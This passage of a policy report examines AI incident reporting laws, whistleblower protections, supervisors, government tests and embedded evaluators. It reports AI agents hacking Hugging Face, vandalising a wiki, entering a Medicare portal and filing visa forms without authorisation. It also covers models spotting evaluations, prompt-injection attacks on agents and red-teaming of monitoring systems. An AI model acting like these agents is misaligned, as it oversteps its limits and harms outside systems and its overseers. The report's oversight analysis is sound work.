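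The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (summarised in DLA Piper, 2025). In non-binding guidance, the Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

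It is unclear whether the EU duty covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during tests but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Many specialists think the Act does not cover such incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and the Commission had not found a breach of the Act.

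The United States had no general federal duty to report AI incidents as of 16 September 2026, when CNA reviewed the law. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors, may not have to report it. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October, so the rule for public companies may soon apply to it.

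### Five incidents under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the published facts of five incidents. The last column uses voluntary federal guidance from October 2026, which defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

| Incident | California: 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | New York and Illinois, from 2027: 72 hours, state office or agency | EU: without undue delay, AI Office | Federal guidance: voluntary, to NIST, NSA and CISA |
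|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | No | Disputed; OpenAI notified the office | Yes |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | No: no injury or catastrophe | No | Disputed; OpenAI sent a report | Yes |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | No: same reason | No | Probably not: no known effect in the EU | Yes |
| Anthropic model submits visa forms | No: same reason | No | Probably not: same reason | Yes |
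| Contractors gain access to Mythos Preview | No: no injury | No | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | No: people did it |

Only the California answer about the Hugging Face case comes from officials. It appears in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The other answers are interpretations of the laws' wording, and a court or regulator might disagree. But the state laws would probably have produced no report in any of the five cases, however short their deadlines.

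The EU's duty was vaguer and its scope doubtful, but it brought in more information and gave officials a reason to ask questions. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports Commission officials as saying that both companies told them about their July disclosures before making them public. By that account, the Commission learned of these events earlier than most authorities did. The AI Office then judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident insufficient and opened an investigation.

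The German case best shows what a company's own classification can hide. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that outside researchers counted 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and made 14,666 changes to a collaborative website for software developers between 11 May and 2 July. The agents used the site to share results and hints, and some tried to exploit its security flaws. OpenAI knew about the episode but did not disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. OpenAI then said it would develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity short of a security breach.

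### The federal steps since October

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to immediately report incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The task force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called this a national security obligation. But Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. A company that ignored the demand might lose the administration's goodwill, which matters after the Fable shutdown, but it is unclear what law the company would have broken.

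At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

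The practices are the most detailed American guidance so far. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, under the practices, companies should expect agents to find mistakes in their security settings and should build ways to stop agents quickly. Companies should also run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and assess the risk before they start or resume work. Hoefer adds that they should keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agents did, and find the underlying cause.

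An event counts as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. If an attacker plants instructions that make the agent misbehave, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and therefore as primarily an ordinary cybersecurity problem. Separating out these attacks is useful for research, but a company often won't know at first whether an attacker was involved. A reporting form would work better if it covered events with or without an attacker and left classifying them until later.

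Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due at about the beginning of February 2027. At a meeting in November it moved towards leniency, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Protecting these victims would do little to make a developer admit that its own agent was the attacker.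 Geller's account looks somewhat stronger on this point because it quotes the task force's wording, whereas Bloomberg relied on an unnamed official. Michael was still working on the reporting process.

Several bills in Congress would legally require AI developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a June proposal on dangerous capabilities. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*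 (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill would therefore probably not cover the event that prompted it.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own incident-reporting duties. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, circulated a summary of a version that would keep stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft bill would send reports of major incidents to the Commerce Department and override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and are likely to press for rules on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns, however, that divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

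Australia may act sooner. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare break-in, including one to consider compulsory incident reports with fixed deadlines, and the prime minister promised a new AI safety regulator (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*).

### GovAI's proposals and the problem of too many reports

GovAI's brief argues that the existing rules neither bring incidents to light reliably nor make sure that other developers learn from them. It recommends that policymakers:

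- extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

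Under the first two proposals, the law would cover most of the incidents in the table. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a broad definition can bury important reports under trivial ones. For example, OpenAI would have had to file 14,666 reports about the German wiki if every unauthorised change were a separate incident, but only one if the rule grouped related actions by cause. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for concentrating on single failures by single agents, which could miss harm that accumulates through many small actions.

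With sensible grouping, the number of incidents to report looks manageable. Fennick Labs, the invented developer whose quarterly return appears above, had an estimated 57 breaches of agents' permissions in three months. Ten similar companies would have about 2,280 a year, little more than the number of aviation reports NASA receives in a week. The total would be far larger if officials asked for everything that might be a near miss. When Anthropic searched its records, its screening flagged millions for every serious breach it found.

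A regulator could therefore ask for individual reports only when an agent reached an outside system, evaded monitoring or kept going after someone tried to stop it. Companies could report smaller breaches as totals in the quarterly return and describe a random sample in full, since a company that chooses its own examples may choose harmless ones. This would answer most of the California Report's objection, provided that officials had enough staff to read the reports. Companies would still disagree about borderline cases, and a new kind of failure might fit none of the categories.

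The proposal on attribution also helps determine who has to report. A website owner who finds strange activity may not know which developer to call, and a developer can't report an agent it doesn't recognise as its own. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software components, only after outsiders had published them. The duty to preserve data is less burdensome than the rest and probably the most urgent, because investigators can't recover logs that a company has deleted.

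Safe harbours are harder to judge. Hoefer observes that a candid report may show prosecutors and plaintiffs what a company knew and when. Yet the legal threat may be weaker than developers fear. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself. Clayton disagrees, arguing that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. While the law is this uncertain, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against reporting.

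Aviation's limits on immunity are a starting point, but a developer could not meet all of them. A company that runs thousands of agents may have several violations a year, so a rule that allowed one in five years would soon exclude everyone. Lawmakers could instead withdraw protection when a company hid an incident, acted deliberately, or had the same failure again after reporting it fixed. Victims should still be able to claim compensation. Otherwise a developer could report a break-in promptly and leave the damaged company to pay for it.

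### What employees can reveal

A reporting form contains what the company has concluded, but an employee can tell officials that colleagues disagreed, that managers shortened a test to meet a release date, or that reviewers approve code without reading it. The OpenAI team that saw agents communicating without permission in late May had information that no state form would have covered. Any member could have reported it to an official, if they had recognised its importance and felt safe doing so.

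California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Contractors and engineers on other teams may not qualify for SB 53's protection. California's general labour law protects a wider group of employees, but it covers reports of legal violations, and a dangerous experiment may be legal.

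Federal law has the same weakness. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who discloses a near miss may therefore have little protection if the law did not require the company to report it. A bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and safety risks as well as violations, but Congress has not passed it.

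The EU's channel is open to more people. The AI Office has a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can anonymously report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An American engineer at an American company could use the inbox, but EU law would do little to protect her if her employer dismissed her in San Francisco.

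Confidentiality agreements can discourage even lawful disclosures. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from that commitment. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from going to regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible securities law violations, but don't cover every safety concern.

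Employees may keep quiet even when the law protects them from retaliation. Few companies develop frontier AI, so a researcher who angers one may worry that the others won't hire them, and some staff need their employer's support to remain in the country. If only four people knew about a failed test, their employer would soon work out who had sent an anonymous report about it. Laws against retaliation usually give a dismissed employee a claim in court, which may take years to resolve.

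Companies have begun to set up their own reporting channels. OpenAI announced a scheme in September that lets any employee flag a case for its safety teams. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable, so the most important cases could take the longest. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI's safety framework says that employees have whistleblower protections when they tell agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A worrying pattern of near misses might not count as an imminent threat.

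Employees can be wrong. They may see only part of a project, misunderstand another team's safeguard or have a grievance against a manager. An official who receives a tip needs enough access to the company's records to check whether it is true, and should request them without revealing who sent the tip.

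## Checking what developers say

Officials who receive a regulatory filing, an incident report or a tip have to check whether it is true. They can send their own staff into the company, have a government institute test its models, rely on independent auditors, or look for evidence that the company does not control.

| | Who pays | Access needed | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
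| Supervisors | Usually the supervised firms, through fees | Documents, meetings and staff, by legal right | How a company makes decisions and whether it follows its own rules | Officials grow deferential, act arbitrarily or are too few |
| Government tests | Taxpayers | The model, with and without safeguards | What the model can do under test conditions | The company withholds the model, or the test misleads |
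| Independent audits | The company, or the auditor's donors | Whatever the law or contract allows | Whether particular claims are true | The company picks the auditor or limits the work |
| Outside evidence | Whoever collects it | None | Roughly how much hardware and money a company has | It shows little about models or how staff use them |

### Supervisors with access

*Supervision* is continuing oversight by officials who can obtain non-public information and have discretion to act on it. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that this approach suits a technology that changes quickly and whose worst risks are still speculative. Legislators would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports and could read internal documents, interview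 employees at any level and observe meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Wills argues for giving officials both information and discretion. Officials with information but no discretion would have to wait for a new rule whenever they found a new danger. With both, they could start with informal advice and become stricter only if it failed. Companies would then have a reason to be open, since they could hope for lighter treatment in return.

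Bank examiners already check what banks tell them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams at the largest American banks all year. They read board and risk committee papers, meet managers regularly, and grade loans from the bank's files to compare with the bank's own grades. When they find a weakness, they write to the bank, usually in confidence, and follow up until it is fixed. The banks pay for this through fees.

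The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. An inspector often starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs. She then attends the plant's morning meeting, reads newly reported faults, and walks around the plant to watch tests and repairs. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that she is coming. Inspectors can stay at one plant for at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. The NRC publishes most of their findings. Operators pay fees of roughly $5 million a year for each reactor.

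People in these jobs still miss things. About 65 OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan in early 2012, when the London Whale's trades were growing. A Senate investigation found that the trading office had left its results out of routine reports to the OCC for several months and that the examiners had not noticed. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, resident inspectors were on site while acid from a slow leak ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, when only a thin steel lining was left. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. The agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

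Supervisors can also become too deferential, a mild form of regulatory *capture*. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. His report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where companies pay far more than the government, as AI companies do. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, a fraction of what a leading developer may pay. Officials who hope to work for a developer soon may also hesitate to challenge it.

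Supervisors can also use their discretion arbitrarily. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks asking them to pause or not expand their cryptocurrency business. No published rule forbade that business, and the letters stayed confidential until a lawsuit made them public. Wills accepts that supervision can leave companies unsure how to comply, that officials may overreach, and that their files would attract hackers. He thinks careful design can contain these problems. Written reasons and a right of appeal would help with the first two but would also slow the supervisor down.

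### When a company's staff do the checking: the Boeing 737 MAX

An agency with too few experts may ask the company's own employees to do the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise an aircraft maker's staff to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further than before. Officials who set the pilots' training did not learn of the change, and Boeing persuaded them to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings later activated MCAS on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March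 2019, killing 346 people.

A 2019 review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

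After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and barred managers from interfering with those employees' work.

AI regulators depend on developers' staff even more, because in most cases the developer designs the test, runs it and decides what the result means. Complete independence isn't practical, since few people outside these companies know how their systems work. An agency could still keep the most important judgements for itself, such as whether an internal model may start training runs without approval. It could also require the company to report every late change to a system that officials have already reviewed. Such a rule might have brought MCAS back to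 the FAA's attention.

### Tests by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, and the British one has had trouble accessing American models. OpenAI, in a statement for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, describes the two institutes and the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research as an additional layer of validation for its own review.

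Published results show that government testers can find faults a company has missed. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user. By OpenAI's account, CAISI's staff combined two previously unknown security flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and could take over its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute also attacked the product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given the institute details of how the safeguards worked and versions of the model without some of them, so its testers did not have to guess.

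Another experiment showed how much test results depend on the testers' effort. In January 2025 the American institute tried to hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding malicious instructions in the material it read. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 81 percent after testers developed new attacks for this model. An official who saw only the 11 percent figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

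Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers, which private testers lack, and they do not need the developer's money. But an institute that relies on developers' invitations has reason to keep them happy, and a test of a model is little evidence of whether the company monitors it properly while it is in use.

### Why a test can mislead

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 records of AI systems, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour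 elsewhere, though it doesn't show that a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test. Testers can use more realistic tasks or records of real work, but companies may be reluctant to share those records.

Outside testers often have little time. METR got access to OpenAI's o3 three weeks before its release in April 2025, while customers had months after that to find better ways of using it. A low score after a short test may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers had not yet found a way to elicit it.

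The version under test may also differ from the one people use. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. LMArena later added the version Meta had released for download, which came 32nd. The same could happen in a safety test if a developer changed a model's training or safeguards afterwards, which is another reason to give each set of weights its own code.

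In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the last version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals nothing about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

The newest models can also approach or exceed the limit of what a set of tasks can measure, as METR found with Mythos Preview. Experts take weeks to write and check harder tasks, and by then developers may have trained another model.

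Tests can exaggerate danger as well. A simulated network with nobody defending it is easier to attack than a real company, and a model may have seen the answers during training. A regulator should therefore ask for the test conditions along with each score.

### Audits and who pays for them

An audit compares what a company does with a standard or with its own claims. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. The value of these audits will depend partly on what the auditors check, because a developer could follow a weak safety framework perfectly and pass.

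Auditors have long had financial conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. They assigned auditors at random to some of the 473 audited plants in the study. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other teams repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary auditors to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants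 they audited cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, and the experiment changed several things at once. But it is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the company doesn't choose or pay them and someone checks their work.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give them "employee-like access". Later that month, leading developers agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the one-page accord did not specify how.

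Anthropic began with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reports and no settled way to fund their work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in a public letter against such commercial ties, which resemble Andersen's with Enron.

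Control over publication was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. OpenAI had already set out principles that included time for the developer to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Allowing this time is common practice for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers, but the evaluator needs a fixed deadline so that the developer cannot delay publication indefinitely.

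Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of the arrangements.

| | Team and period | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
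| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal model; selected tests and records | Transluce edits its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

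The details about METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR's team at Anthropic has by far the most freedom of the four. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station at large banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR's team also has only six people, while the OCC has 65 at JPMorgan. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that such a small team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

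OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees would report a manager's mistake under that rule. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

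Staff also had a recent reason to be cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

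The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most, because regulators know least about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but no public official has a right to the report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but calls the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, is closer to a contractor.

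Apollo's design makes good use of limited access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas to examine: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. Each can be stated as a claim that the evidence supports or contradicts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A regulator could use such a report to decide what information to demand.

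Earlier work suggests that even short visits can be productive. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found weaknesses (METR lists both). Four companies gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Outside tests of released models could not have supported that conclusion.

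The Hugging Face inquiry shows how limited time can weaken an investigation. METR and Redwood first had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

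METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August. Taking no payment from developers removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on them for access. METR and Redwood admitted that while editing the Hugging Face report they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. A legal right of entry would largely remove that worry.

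Litigation is another way to obtain records. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce documents that an invited evaluator may never see, but a case can take years and usually starts after the harm has occurred.

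### How many cases to check

An inspector cannot read every record of what a developer's models do, but a modest random sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose that a share *r* of a company's internal deployments break a rule, for example by giving an agent internet access without approval. If she checks *n* deployments, she finds at least one breach with probability:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is 2 percent, each check has a 98 percent chance of finding nothing. The chance that 50 checks all find nothing is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so she has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one breach. With 150 checks, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

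The calculation assumes that she picks at random from a complete list, that the list is much longer than her sample, that the company cannot alter the chosen cases before she sees them, and that she recognises every breach she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the rate she can detect falls to 1 percent, and her chance of finding at least one breach falls to about 39 percent with 50 checks and 78 percent with 150. If the company has left every offending deployment off the list, she will find none of them, however large her sample. She should therefore compare the list with records the company needs for its own purposes, such as logs of computing use.

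Random checks are poor at finding rare dangers. If one deployment in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 150 has about a 1.5 percent chance of including one, and a regulator would need to check about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. To find rare dangers, the regulator would do better to examine the agents with the widest permissions first, and use a random sample to estimate how often ordinary rules are broken.

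### Evidence the company does not control

Bernard Madoff, an American investment manager, claimed for years to be trading shares for his clients but made almost no trades. The SEC investigated him several times before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Its inspector general found that staff had caught him in contradictions but had never properly checked his trades with an independent party. The clearing house that held shares for the market could have shown that he did not own what he claimed.

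Physical evidence can also be used to check claims about AI hardware. In 2025 xAI was running a large data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines. It had applied for a permit for 15 turbines, and the city's mayor had said that only 15 were in use. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew over the site and counted 35 turbines. Its thermal images indicated that 33 were running.

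Officials can also roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from its power use. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its share of the server and cooling. A site that uses 100 megawatts could therefore run about 70,000 of them. At the training speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 41 days. Newer chips do more work for each unit of power, so officials would need to know which chips the site has.

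Filings by companies that sell shares to the public are another source. Before listing in the United States, a company files a registration statement called an S-1, which must include audited accounts and disclose major risks, important contracts and any dependence on a few customers. Investors can sue over material errors or omissions. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in its 2025 filing that it had more than 250,000 of them and over 360 megawatts of active power. That is about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, which fits the estimate above. CoreWeave also disclosed that Microsoft had supplied 62 percent of its revenue in 2024.

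Officials can also compare what Anthropic tells regulators with the research spending, computing contracts and risks described in its S-1 of October 2026. If a developer warned investors that it might lose control of its agents but told a state office that the risk was negligible, officials should ask why. An S-1 has considerable limits as a check because it exists to inform investors. Companies can ask to keep parts of contracts secret, and lawyers tend to list every imaginable risk in general terms. Privately owned developers do not file an S-1.

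| Evidence | Entry on the sector map it can help to confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and permits | Computing stock; possible timing of training runs | Which company is using the chips, and for what |
| Satellite and aerial images | Computing stock: location, size and date of opening | What is inside the building |
| Chip makers' sales records | Computing stock | Resold, smuggled or rented chips |
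| Securities filings | Shared suppliers; spending on computing and research | Test results, internal deployment and security in practice |

Chip sales are an imperfect check on developers' claims, because the buyer may not be the user. In August 2025 Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers had accounted for 39 percent of its quarterly revenue. Direct customers include manufacturers that build the chips into servers for others. A regulator with the power to demand sales records could trace the chips further than the public can.

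None of this evidence can confirm what an internal model can do, how agents behave, or how well a company's safeguards work. A sudden drop in a site's power use might mean that a training run has ended or only that customer demand has fallen, so the evidence is most useful as a reason for regulators to ask questions.

### Private verifiers or an industry body

Ball, the former White House adviser, would give much of the checking to private organisations. In his April 2026 article, he argues that AI poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to handle, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. Under his proposal, private groups would inspect the largest developers and answer federal officials' questions, while government agencies would test for dangers to national security.

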